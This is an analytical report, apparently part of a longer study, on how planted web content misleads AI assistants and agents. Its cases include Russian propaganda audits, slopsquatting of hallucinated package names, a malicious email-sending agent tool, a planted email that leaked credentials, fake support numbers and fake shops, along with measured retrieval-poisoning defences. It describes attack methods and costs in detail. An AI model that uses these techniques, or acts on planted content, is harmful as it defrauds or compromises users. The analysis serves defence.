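Even the same chatbot may answer a question differently when asked again. GDI asked Mistral the Volnoye question eight times. Some answers reported the capture as fact, and others said there was no evidence for it. Auditors who ask each question only once could easily record either result.

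NewsGuard's more recent audits suggest that the problem persists. In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated ten false claims in the news more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots again in May but shares the results only on request. These audits cover false news claims in general, so comparing them with the March 2025 Pravda test can't show a trend.

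### When an assistant cites state media

FDD's 57% figure measures which sources an assistant recommends. FDD asked ChatGPT 5.0, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and tensions over Taiwan. Every prompt ended with "Cite your sources", so the models probably gave more citations than an ordinary user would see.

The rate also depends on FDD's definition of state-aligned media. FDD's experts judged each outlet by hand. They classed Al Jazeera as state-aligned because of its Qatari funding, its ties to the ruling family and Qatar's lack of press freedom, but excluded the BBC, which is publicly funded but editorially independent. The models cited Al Jazeera on 52% of the questions, so someone who doesn't class it with Russia's TASS would probably get a much lower rate. Pravda and TASS appeared in the citations for 20% of the neutral questions about Ukraine.

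An assistant can cite a source without adopting its version of events. ChatGPT told FDD that Israel controlled more than 50% of Gaza, but cited one article that gave a figure of 70% and another that gave 81%. The higher figures also covered no-go zones and areas under displacement orders, so the three numbers don't measure the same thing, although FDD calls the difference a serious factual divergence.

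The language of a question can matter more than its wording. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google AI Overviews about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. These answers are the Latvian part of the NATO centre's study, which found few citations to the Pravda network. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian.

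Defence24 reports Russian-language rates of 57.5% for Gemini, 41.4% for Claude, 20% for Google AI Overviews and 16.8% for OpenAI Search. The assistants cited such a source in 80% of answers to a question about discrimination against Russian speakers, compared with 56.7% for a neutral question about minority-language rights. Some of these citations may be appropriate, since an answer about Russia's position may need to cite its foreign ministry.

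Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots give users access to material from sanctioned Russian state media, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

### Deliberate grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues consider whether deliberate grooming or data voids explain the Pravda links. They argue that if grooming worked, the links would appear in answers to all kinds of questions. They found them only in answers about narrow subjects, so they favour data voids as the explanation.

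This is a reasonable argument against the idea that Pravda has broadly contaminated the models' answers, but a much weaker one against grooming through retrieval. Planted pages work best in data voids, so successful grooming through retrieval would also produce the pattern the researchers saw, with links appearing mostly on narrow questions.

Alyukov and colleagues also argue that an operation meant to exploit data voids would concentrate on niche stories, whereas Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered it. But Pravda publishes so much that it can fill many voids without targeting them. They acknowledge that someone could target particular voids or create them artificially. The "not manipulation" in their subtitle is therefore stronger than their evidence supports.

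States can create a data void by attaching a false story to an unusual name. Lawfare describes false claims that Zelensky used stolen aid to buy the Vuni Palace hotel in Cyprus, a villa in Tuscany and a superyacht called "My Legacy". When NewsGuard tested ten models on such stories, several repeated them as fact and cited Russian propaganda sites.

The two sides' positions are closer than their headlines. In October 2024, five months before NewsGuard's report on grooming, its co-chief executive also blamed data voids (Crovitz, in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*). A deliberate campaign can create a propaganda page that a search then returns because of a data void. The leaked Project 2026 files are evidence that at least one Kremlin contractor intended to influence AI systems this way.

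People still disagree about how much new, AI-directed propaganda adds to what Russia was already publishing. In September 2026, the director of the NATO centre, Jānis Sārts, said that deliberate poisoning had most likely occurred around the Latvian election. According to bb.lv's *При запросах о выборах в Латвии ИИ на русском чаще опирается* (2026), he said a similar test in another country had not produced such results.

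The centre's full study, published in November, gives little support to that conclusion. Exposure to hostile-state sources did not increase before the election, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve pages. In Sweden, 20.9% of Russian-language answers cited such sources, compared with at most 0.6% in Swedish, English, Arabic or Somali, so the gap between languages isn't unique to Latvia. If Sweden was the country that Sārts meant, the full study contradicts him.

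Demos makes a stronger claim about intent. Miller reports that 98% of the foundation's audited pages let AI crawlers extract unlimited text, and presents this as evidence that the pages were systematically configured for machines. flyingpenguin replies that a standard WordPress plugin applies this setting by default, and that Demos's own page announcing the report has it too. If so, the setting is very weak evidence of what the site's owners intended.

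The blog post also objects that Demos did not check whether the false claims came from retrieval or from the models' training data. The answers contained 437 different links, which suggests that retrieval played some part, but citations alone don't show where an answer came from.

Alyukov and colleagues warn that exaggerating such operations can help the people who run them, because Kremlin contractors use claims of influence to justify their budgets. Their preferred remedy is more reliable reporting on neglected subjects. This would help whichever explanation is right, because it would also make a deliberate campaign less effective.

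### What the audits can't separate

To measure the effect of planted pages, researchers would have to ask the same questions before and after publication, or with and without the pages in the search results. The effect is the difference between two rates:

$$\text{effect of planting} = \Pr[\text{repeats claim} \mid \text{pages present}] - \Pr[\text{repeats claim} \mid \text{pages absent}]$$

None of the main audits measures how often chatbots repeat a claim without the planted pages. If a chatbot repeated a claim in 30% of answers with the pages present and 25% without them, planting would account for only 5 percentage points. The other 25 would have other causes, such as training, invention, genuine news reports of the claim or the chatbot's tendency to agree with the question.

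Alyukov and colleagues found only four answers that used Pravda links to support a false claim, so at least 17 of the 21 false answers had no Pravda link supporting the false claim. Gemini gave most of the false answers, but nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Gemini may have read Pravda pages without citing them, but the visible evidence doesn't connect the network to most of the errors.

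NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. The sources may have caused the failures, or the harder questions may have concerned subjects with little reliable coverage, which would explain both the poor sources and the failures.

GDI came closest to the necessary experiment. It compared 34 matched pairs of Claude's answers, one with a list of 191 sites to exclude and one without. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the list and one with it. Yet excluding them did not clearly reduce agreement with the false claims. In one condition, 10 of the 34 answers agreed with the claims, and in the other, 13 did.

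With so few answers, chance could produce a difference of about 20 percentage points, so a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Other websites may also have carried the same claims, and blocking a Russian news agency doesn't remove its statement from an outlet that has quoted it. A better experiment would remove the copies as well, use several hundred questions and repeat each one.

A before-and-after test is harder because researchers seldom know what a propagandist is about to publish. They could write questions about likely subjects in advance and ask the assistants every day, but the assistants and the rest of the news would also change during the test. Asking about similar events that no campaign had targeted would give some idea of how much those changes mattered.

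NPR also compared chatbots with ordinary search to see whether people would do better without a chatbot. It counted a search engine as failing if the only relevant results on the first page repeated the false claim uncritically. By that standard, chatbots failed less often than search engines, while AI summaries failed more often. Both the chatbots and the search engines could find the planted pages, so the comparison doesn't show what those pages contributed to the failures.

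### How often this happens in ordinary use

Google told NPR that the questions in its test were rare and didn't represent normal use. Google has an interest in saying so, but the point is sound. Alyukov and colleagues note that a chatbot repeats disinformation only if a user asks a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards then fail.

If one question in 2,000 concerned a state-backed falsehood and chatbots repeated the claim in a quarter of those cases, one answer in 8,000 would be affected. The audits provide estimates of how often chatbots repeat such claims when asked about them, but only the AI companies have the conversations needed to estimate how often users raise them. Alyukov and colleagues ask the companies to publish aggregated data.

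Some groups could also have much greater exposure than the average. Someone in Latvia who asks about politics in Russian is far more likely to see a hostile-state source than someone who asks in Latvian. A user who has just read a false story on Telegram is also more likely to ask about it.

Web traffic offers some evidence from real users. 24tv.ua's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою*, relaying an analysis by Insight News, reports that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to sanctioned or pro-Kremlin sites between October and December 2025, or about 3,300 a day. ChatGPT sent more than 88,000 visits to RT during the quarter, which is tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of views that large sites of this kind get from other sources.

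The smaller sites get a larger share of their referrals from chatbots. Claude accounted for almost 10% of referrals to News Pravda, and ChatGPT for 7.5% of referrals to Réseau International, a French-language pro-Kremlin site. These sites have small audiences, so those shares may still represent very few people.

We can't work out from these visits how many false answers chatbots gave. Some users may have asked what RT was reporting, and others may have opened the link because they doubted the answer. The count also leaves out anyone who accepted a false answer without clicking on a source. The visits don't show whether anyone changed their mind, and the NATO study of the Latvian election didn't establish that either.

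## Planted information that leads to compromised software and fraud

A false answer about a war or a fitness tracker does harm only if somebody believes it, but an AI system that can run programs, send messages or spend money may act on false information before anyone reads it. Even from an ordinary chatbot, a false phone number for a bank can lead directly to a loss, because someone who asks for the number usually intends to call it.

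### From a request to an installed package

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant for a program that reads invoices. The assistant first chooses an outside package to do most of the work. It may recall a name from training or find one in documentation, a tutorial or a registry's search results. Anyone who wrote one of those pages can influence which package the assistant chooses.

The assistant then writes code that uses the package, often with a command to install it. The developer runs the command, or an agent runs it without asking. The command starts a package manager, which looks up the exact name in a registry and downloads the package listed under it. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. The package manager has no way to check whether this is the intended package, so whoever registered the name decides what the developer gets.

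The downloaded code then runs, sometimes during installation, and usually with the developer's access to files and passwords. An agent may also read and follow the package's instructions and error messages, which the package's author wrote.

Planted text can therefore change the result when the assistant chooses a package and again after installation. Between those two points, the name alone determines what gets installed, so an attacker who owns the name the assistant chose can succeed even if the assistant has never read anything the attacker wrote.

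### Names that models invent

Coding models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, which researchers call package hallucination. A developer who tries to install one gets an error message. But if an attacker registers the invented name and uploads malware under it, the next developer who follows the same recommendation installs the malware. In April 2025, Seth Larson, who works on Python security, suggested calling this attack "slopsquatting". The attack is a variant of typosquatting, in which attackers register likely misspellings of real package names.

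Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement of how often models name packages that don't exist, in *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript, and checked the packages that the models named against the registries' lists. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names in all.

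These rates are based on more than the generated code. *Package Hallucinations* (2025), a shorter account of the study, explains that the researchers looked for installation commands in the answers and also asked each model which packages its code needed and which could help with the original question. A developer who never asks for a list of packages would not see some of the invented names.

An invented name is useful to an attacker only if a model produces it again. According to the security company Socket, the researchers reran 500 prompts that had led to invented names, ten times each. About 45% of the names came back every time, and about 60% came back at least once. An attacker can identify the stable names by repeating the question. The test doesn't show how often a name turns up when developers word the question differently.

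Registering such a name is a very cheap way to plant information. Unlike an invented product, an invented package name needs no advertising, because the model recommends it to developers. The attacker also doesn't have to outrank anyone, because a package manager looks for an exact match and each name has only one owner.

Registration on PyPI and npm is free, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. The main cost is finding the names. Churilov (2026) estimates in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that a search on the scale of his study costs about $1,160 in model fees. His study found 2,282 invented names, which works out to about 50 cents per name, and an attacker who needs only a few would pay much less.

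Checking that a package exists before installing it works only until an attacker registers the name. After that, the check passes and the malware installs normally. Spracklen and colleagues add that an attacker can write convincing documentation and set up a code repository for the fake package, which may still fool a developer who investigates further.

Looking packages up reduces the number of invented names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small. Without a defence, 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist, and retrieval cut this to 11.5%. But if an attacker had already registered one of the invented names, the lookup would instead return the malicious package as a real one.

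### Invented names in 2026

Churilov repeated the 2024 experiment on five newer models in April 2026, using the original prompts and collecting 199,840 answers. He checked the names against the live registries in November. The models could not search, so an agent that looks up packages may do better.

| Model | Package mentions that were invented | Answers with an invented package | Refusals or empty answers |
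|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks last in the first column and first in the second, mostly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts, and an answer without code can't contain an invented package.

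DeepSeek's weights are open, and its rate is close to those of the commercial models, so the large 2024 gap between open and commercial models has closed among the leading ones. Smaller open models may still do much worse, as the 24.7% average in the test of defences suggests. The best 2026 result, 3.63%, is almost the same as the best 2024 result, 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo.

That comparison probably makes the newer models look a little better than they are. The first versions of Churilov's study reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10%, but he later found that about a fifth of the apparently invented names were measurement errors. In Python, for example, a package's import name can differ from its registry name, so correct code can appear to refer to a missing package. The 2024 rates did not get the same corrections. The two studies also collected names differently, since Churilov took them only from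 the answers and never asked the models for lists.

All five models invented the same 104 names. These make up less than 5% of the 2,282 names in the study but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. An attacker could cover a large share of the mistakes with a few registrations and reach users of four companies' models at once. Churilov suggests that the models learned the same informal names from the same tutorials. If so, a developer that improved its own model wouldn't remove the names from the others.

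Attackers can't register some of the 104 names. Four belong to a section of npm that an organisation controls, and PyPI bans some names and treats certain spellings as equivalent. PyPI's security team told Churilov that 41 names on an earlier version of his list could still be registered, but the list has since changed.

Invented packages were also more common when a language model had written the questions, at about 5% of mentions, compared with 2% to 3% for questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Old forum questions may be in the models' training data, along with correct answers, so the lower rates could understate how often the models invent packages. Real requests to coding assistants probably include both familiar and unusual tasks.

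### Has anyone used the names?

In the best-known demonstration, a researcher uploaded a package with no code or description as huggingface-cli, a name that models had invented. It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. It is unclear how many came from people following an AI's advice, because automated systems also download new packages to copy and scan them. Developers could also have guessed the name, since huggingface-cli is a real command that comes with a differently named package.

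Churilov's data is better evidence of what happens outside demonstrations. Between the end of April and early November 2026, somebody registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1%. One of these packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the files in the other 22, so more of them could be malicious.

Even the malicious package may have had nothing to do with AI. More than half of the 104 shared names differ from a real package's name by one character, which makes them attractive to ordinary typosquatters as well. Researchers and defenders also register invented names to keep them from attackers. Churilov therefore draws no conclusions about why people registered the names, and he reports no victims.

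His list of shared names was accidentally public for six months, which let him test whether publishing invented names attracts attackers. One of the 104 published names was registered in that time, about the same rate as for the unpublished ones. But the test could have detected only a large effect, a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. The list also received little attention, and attackers don't need it because they can get such names by asking the models.

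Churilov also found at least 23 names that the models still suggested even though the registries had removed malware published under them. He calls these names natural targets for slopsquatting. That seems too broad, because npm now holds 13 of them itself with placeholder packages, and Socket classed a name with this kind of placeholder as not exploitable. The risk is clearer for the ten on PyPI, where nothing has replaced the malicious packages, although PyPI may have banned some of those names.

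The technique is inexpensive, the names that models invent are predictable, and at least one package with an invented name has contained malware. But there is no confirmed case in which a model invented a name, an attacker registered it for that reason, and a developer lost something by installing it. Such a case would be hard to confirm because the developer would need to have kept the conversation with the model, and the attacker's motive would still be a guess.

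### False documentation and malicious tools

At least one person has lost money because of false documentation. *Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (Luo, Peng and colleagues) describes a man who used code from an AI assistant to work with Solana, a cryptocurrency network. The code connected to a fake Solana service that tricked him into sending his private key, which controls his cryptocurrency wallet. Thieves emptied the wallet within 30 minutes.

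As this case shows, this kind of attack doesn't need to reach many people. Almost nobody has an opinion about Solana's programming interface, so the fake service would have been useless as propaganda, but a person who needs the interface has money in the system and expects to enter a key. The case doesn't show whether the thieves designed their site for AI systems or meant to deceive anyone who searched for a Solana service. However, a second-hand account on wizcazea.pages.dev describes fraudsters who promoted a fake blockchain service to developers through code repositories and blog articles, the same methods someone would use to try to reach a coding assistant.

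Luo and colleagues also tested seven commercial AI search products with queries built around web addresses already known to be malicious. They judged 47% of the answers risky, and 34% directly cited the harmful content. Ordinary users would see such answers far less often, because few ask about a malicious site by its address. The risk was slightly lower when the researchers asked in ordinary sentences instead.

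Agents add another kind of registry, which lists tools that developers install to let an agent read email, search a database or make a payment. The tool's author writes the description that the model uses to decide when to call the tool, and often the code that handles the user's data. In September 2025, the company Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email, was secretly sending its author a copy of each message. Earlier versions had worked as advertised, so a developer who examined one of them before installing it would have found nothing wrong.

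This was a real attack rather than a demonstration, but the harm came from the package's code rather than from a false claim in a model's output. The false information was the package's identity, which made it look like a tool from the email company Postmark. A model that chooses tools by their names and descriptions has little other information to judge them by. Making a model more cautious can also lead it to reject genuine add-ons, as Chen and colleagues found.

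An attacker may not need the user to install anything if the agent already has access to something valuable. In a demonstration at USENIX Security in 2026, Chang and colleagues used a single planted email to make an agent leak credentials (account passwords and keys). An email goes straight to its target, and an agent that handles someone's inbox will normally read it, whereas most planted pages have to compete for a place in search results. The researchers carried out the attack under controlled conditions, so it is evidence that the method can work, but not that criminals are using it.

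That attack is a form of indirect prompt injection if the email tells the agent what to do. False data can have the same effect without a command. For example, if an agent pays invoices, a message with a changed account number could redirect a payment even though the agent follows its instructions correctly. Training a model to ignore commands in emails would not prevent this.

### False support lines

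For years, fraudsters have put fake customer-service numbers on the web for people to find through Google. AI answers now include some of these numbers. Gizmodo describes a report by the security company Aurascape on scam numbers that appeared in Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. ISPreview (2026) reports that Virgin Media O2, a British telecoms company, warned customers about the same problem in April 2026. The warning helps corroborate the report because Virgin Media O2 doesn't sell protection against such scams.

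The largest campaign researchers have described is "Dark Sourcery", which the Israeli company Vigilance Security reported in September 2026. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability*, Vigilance's researchers found attacks involving 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and several large banks. The fraudsters publish posts, documents and reviews that look like customer support but list phone numbers belonging to them. Many of these items are on university and government websites, which search engines tend to trust.

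When a customer calls, a professional-sounding agent offers to help with a cancelled flight or a bank account. Globes reports that the call centres charge far more than the official fees. Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima* reports that the researchers phoned some of the numbers, and that the people who answered could go on to ask for card details. Some of the planted pages linked to fake logins or software updates instead of listing phone numbers, so the same campaign could also steal passwords or infect computers.

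The figure of 374 counts brands whose names appeared in the planted material, not brands for which a chatbot gave out a false number. ilSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* notes that the figure comes from Vigilance Security's own research, not an independent count. Vigilance sells protection, so it has a reason to describe the threat as widespread. Kurir reports that the researchers found tens of thousands of pages but don't know how many people have lost money.

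Fake support numbers have several advantages for fraudsters over other planted claims. A model can't easily use what it learned in training to tell a real phone number from a fake one, because one string of digits looks as plausible as another. The fraudsters also repeat each number on different kinds of websites, and Chen and colleagues found that models are more likely to accept a claim when sources appear to agree in this way. A company's real number may appear on only one page of its website, or nowhere if the company prefers customers to use an app.

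Moderators can remove the posts, but Globes reports that stored copies still reach AI systems. The fraudsters also publish thousands of new posts a day, so removing any one makes little difference.

Google and OpenAI turned down the researchers' reports. Google replied that its reward programme for security flaws does not cover misleading AI answers. OpenAI closed its case because the results were "not reproducible", since a model's answers vary. Jiang and colleagues did find such variation, but a false number that appears in one answer out of 20 can still make money for the fraudster, and an investigator who tries the question two or three times will probably miss it.

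### Login pages and online shops

Language models can get web addresses wrong, just as they do package names. In July 2025, the security company Netcraft asked a language model where to log in to 50 well-known brands. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the model gave 131 addresses, 34% of which the brands did not control. The model was GPT-4.1, which OpenAI has since replaced, according to SC Media's *Incorrect links output by LLMs could lead to phishing, researchers say*.

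The 34% combines the nearly 30% of addresses that were unregistered or inactive with the about 5% that belonged to unrelated businesses. Like an invented package name, an unregistered address is harmless until somebody buys it. The test therefore measured how many openings the model created for attackers, not how many they had used, though people often cite the figure as though a third of the answers led to scams. SC Media also reports one live attack in which Perplexity, when asked for the Wells Fargo login page, gave a phishing site (a fake page for stealing passwords) as its first source.

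Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* describes a later test in which the company asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of large banks and shops. Of 2,905 answers, 1.7% (about 49) contained a malicious link. This figure comes closer to measuring actual danger than the 34% from the first test, which counted every wrong address, malicious or not. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that chatbots improved.

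The most detailed figures on shopping come from Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits. In September 2026, it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about where to buy 151 brands. About 9% of the 6,795 answers contained a website that Podqi classed as risky, according to unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026).

| Chatbot | Answers analysed | Answers with a risky site |
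|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 2,265 | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 2,265 | 8% |
| Gemini | 2,265 | 4% |

Podqi checked 4,437 domains and flagged 718 as "risky". It suspected 351 of being fake or selling counterfeits, but the other 367 were dead. A fraudster can't use a dead address to take anyone's money today, but could register it later. The published figures don't show how many of the 9% of answers contained only dead addresses.

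When an answer included a risky site, the chatbots recommended shopping there 57% of the time, mentioned it without comment 34% of the time, and warned users about it only 9% of the time. So about 5% of all the answers recommended a risky site. ChatGPT warned users most often, in 24% of its answers that included a risky site (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*).

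CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* gives a higher figure from Podqi's research, saying that more than 18% of answers "drew on" a fake, infringing or invalid site. The higher figure may include pages that the chatbots consulted but did not mention, but CBS does not explain the difference. In an example CBS gives, Perplexity called a fake shop the official website of the clothing brand Stussy and recommended it as the best place to start for authentic items.

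Questions about a brand's regional websites or international delivery produced the most errors, with a risky site in 16% of answers. Daily Pakistan's *Online Shopping through ChatGPT could lead Users to Scam Websites, study warns* reports that some of the brands had no shop in the country concerned. Companies seldom publish a page saying that they have no Hungarian shop, which leaves a small data void. The only matching pages may be fakes, and a model that finds nothing may invent an address. Answers about smaller brands, which also have fewer genuine pages about them, included risky sites about twice as often as answers about large ones, according to Origo's *Veszélyes webáruházakat ajánlhat a ChatGPT, a Gemini és a Perplexity* (2026).

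Podqi wrote the questions itself, so the rates don't apply to everything people ask while shopping. The test also doesn't show that anyone built the fake shops for chatbots. Most such shops would exist anyway to catch people who use search engines or click on advertisements. Google told reporters that Gemini provides links so users can check its answers, but a link to the fake shop is little help for that.

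Some shoppers have lost money. Tom's Guide's *I got scammed out of $150 shopping via ChatGPT* describes a journalist's purchase from a fake shop that ChatGPT had recommended. OpenAI replied that it knew of "a small number of potentially deceptive sites" in shopping results. The British scam-checking service Ask Silver also found copies of the shops Dunelm and Russell & Bromley in ChatGPT's results. Russell & Bromley had recently stopped trading as an independent retailer, and Android Authority reports that fraudsters exploited this. When a real shop closes, its website no longer competes with the copies. Researchers suspected deliberate "AI poisoning", but ordinary search results could have led ChatGPT to the same sites.

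### When one success is enough

Propaganda needs many affected answers to have any chance of changing an election or a public debate. An attack on software may need only one installation. Let *p* be the chance that a relevant request to a coding assistant ends with someone installing the attacker's package, and *n* the number of such requests. If the requests are independent,

$$\Pr[\text{at least one installation}] = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

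Suppose that *p* is 1 in 10,000, a rate at which a propaganda campaign would be a complete failure.

| Requests | Expected installations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95% |

One installation can be very valuable to an attacker if the developer maintains a popular package. The attacker may be able to steal the credentials needed to publish a new version and so reach everyone who installs the update, including people who don't use AI. Many programs install updates automatically, whereas each new person who hears a false claim can doubt it.

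Fraudsters can spend more on each affected answer than propagandists can, but less than attackers trying to compromise software. In the earlier cost example, text that stayed up for only two and a half hours cost the attacker $60 for each affected answer. That is too expensive for propaganda, but a fraudster would break even if one in ten users who received those answers lost $600 to the fraud. Fraudsters can therefore afford to target questions that few people ask and to keep replacing pages that moderators delete.

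One installation is enough only in the attacker's best case. The package may land on a student's laptop or in an isolated test environment with nothing worth stealing, or the registry may remove it first, as npm did with the malicious package in Churilov's data. Criminals can also get into the software supply chain in ways that don't depend on a model's recommendations, such as typosquatting or stealing a maintainer's password. This may be why there are so few confirmed attacks through invented package names, even though registering them costs nothing.

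The difference also affects how to read the audits. A chatbot that repeats propaganda in 1% of answers is probably fairly safe for most political questions. At the same rate, a coding agent that installs packages thousands of times a day would make dozens of bad installations. A test of a few hundred requests could easily miss a rate of 1 in 10,000, which is enough for the attacker in the example above.

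## Defences and who pays for them

A defender can stop planted text when someone publishes it, when a search returns it, when the model writes its answer, or when an agent acts on that answer. Stopping it early protects more people but requires someone to judge a page before it has done any harm. The people who judge pages often have no stake in the AI system. Wikipedia editors and most Reddit moderators are unpaid, and AI companies benefit whenever these volunteers delete a planted claim.

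### Before a search can find the page

Moderators catch crude vandalism quickly but have little reason to delete a plausible comment. Package registries have an advantage over moderators because they can scan uploaded code for malicious behaviour. They can also reserve names that models often invent, or hold the first upload under such a name for review. npm already keeps placeholders on 13 of the names in Churilov's data. These measures delay honest developers or deny them a name. An attacker can look for invented names that the registry hasn't reserved, or upload a harmless version first, as the developer of postmark-mcp did.

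Adding reliable pages to a document store can crowd out planted ones. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran 13 attacks on document stores, then repeated them after adding more passages that gave the correct answer. GPT-4o-mini answered each question from the five passages that matched it best. On the Natural Questions store, the black-box PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 62% of the time without the extra passages, 11% with a medium number of them and 3% with a large number. The success rate of the most resilient attack, a version of CorruptRAG, fell from 88% to 50% and then to 20%.

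The extra passages worked largely by pushing planted text out of the top five. This supports Alyukov and colleagues' proposal to improve coverage of neglected subjects, but in the experiment the researchers could add as many matching passages as they liked. On the web, a reporter has to find out what happened before writing a page, while an attacker can generate one in seconds.

News publishers may also get little in return when an assistant summarises their work. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) argues that journalists should work with technology companies against poisoning while continuing to demand payment and credit for the work those companies take.

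### What a search may return

A domain blocklist removes every page on a listed site from the search results, including accurate ones. Attackers respond by opening new domains or getting other sites to carry their false claims. When GDI excluded 191 sites from Claude's searches, those sites almost vanished from the results, but the number of false claims Claude agreed with did not clearly fall.

A reputation score lowers a site's rank instead of removing the site. The score might use the site's age, the links it receives, who owns it and how often it has published false stories. Attackers can fake or borrow some of these signals. Elliott (2026), in *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, describes a feedback loop between Google's AI answers and the fictional website of a real registered company. The company would have passed a registration check, but the phone numbers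 listed for this supposed multinational oil storage firm also belonged to a caterer in Houston, a taxi service near Dallas and a gynaecologist's office.

A search tool can also ignore new websites, or pages that anyone can edit. Ignoring new sites would block a domain registered yesterday, but would also hide a local news site that opened last week. An attacker can get around the age filter by buying an expired domain with a history, which Google has prohibited since March 2024, or by posting on an older website, as the Dark Sourcery fraudsters did on university sites. Excluding editable pages reduced measured quality only slightly in the WARP experiments, though those scores probably missed the value of customers' own experience.

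An assistant can avoid planted pages by not searching. In the benchmark, a system that searched only when it needed to was much harder to attack. But an assistant that seldom searches will give more outdated answers, and it will still usually have to search when asked about something new.

### One vote for each document

Once the pages reach the model, the system can check whether they are independent before it treats their agreement as evidence. Software can group copies and count each group once, but ordinary text matching misses copies that have been reworded, and a strict rule for what counts as a copy also discards genuinely independent reports.

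Another method limits how much influence any single document has. The system gives the model one document at a time, asks the question each time, and takes the most common answer. A planted document then can't change how the model reads the others, however authoritative it looks. RobustRAG, a defence from 2024, works roughly this way, though one version counts keywords instead of whole answers because models word the same answer differently.

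Suppose a search returns ten documents. Seven lead the model to the right answer, one leads it to a particular wrong answer, and two don't answer the question. An attacker replaces *k* of the ten with documents supporting that wrong answer. In the worst case, all *k* replaced documents had supported the right answer.

| Planted pages | Votes for the right answer | Votes for the wrong answer | Result |
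|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 | Right |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | Right |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | Right |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | Wrong |

If *a* documents originally support the right answer and *b* support the most popular wrong one, the right answer is certain to win as long as

$$a-k > b+k, \qquad\text{or}\qquad k < \frac{a-b}{2}.$$

Here (7 − 1)/2 is 3, so the guarantee covers two planted pages but not three. An attack with three pages might still fail, for instance if one replaced a document that didn't answer the question, but the proof no longer rules out success. Chen and colleagues' strongest attacks replaced three of ten results.

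The guarantee is weakest in a data void. If only two of the ten documents answer the question, both correctly, then (2 − 0)/2 is 1 and the method can't guarantee the right answer against even one planted page. The limit also applies to planted documents rather than attackers, so one person with six websites gets six votes. The method can't correct an error that most of the genuine pages share.

Ten separate readings take more computing than one. The method also does badly on questions that need facts from several documents. If one page names a company's founder and another gives that person's birthplace, neither page alone shows where the company's founder was born. A request for the best fitness tracker is also difficult, because honest reviewers may choose different ones.

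### What the defences achieved

Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested RobustRAG and six other defences. The table shows the results of three attacks on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini. The first figure in each cell is the share of questions that received the attacker's answer, and the second is the share answered correctly.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG (black-box) | Prompt injection (black-box) | CorruptRAG-AK |
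|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62%, 27% | 94%, 2% | 88%, 4% |
| Perplexity filter | 60%, 27% | 94%, 3% | 89%, 4% |
| InstructRAG | 57%, 39% | 41%, 54% | 62%, 37% |
| AstuteRAG | 58%, 39% | 42%, 42% | 69%, 23% |
| RobustRAG | 31%, 43% | 28%, 39% | 26%, 46% |
| TrustRAG | 5%, 68% | 3%, 72% | 4%, 70% |

InstructRAG has the model explain how the documents support an answer, and AstuteRAG compares the documents with information the model learned in training. Both helped much more against planted commands than against false evidence.

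RobustRAG cut the success of all three attacks by at least half. Its guarantee can't explain this, because it applies only when planted passages are a minority, and they usually made up most of the five retrieved passages. A test with one planted passage among five would better show how much protection the guarantee provides.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues conclude that even the best current defences protect only partially, although TrustRAG's results look close to a solution. TrustRAG relies on knowledge from the model's training, and Natural Questions mostly asks about established facts that GPT-4o-mini could have learned there. Jung and colleagues found that on fictional events, TrustRAG discarded most of the documents even when there was no attack.

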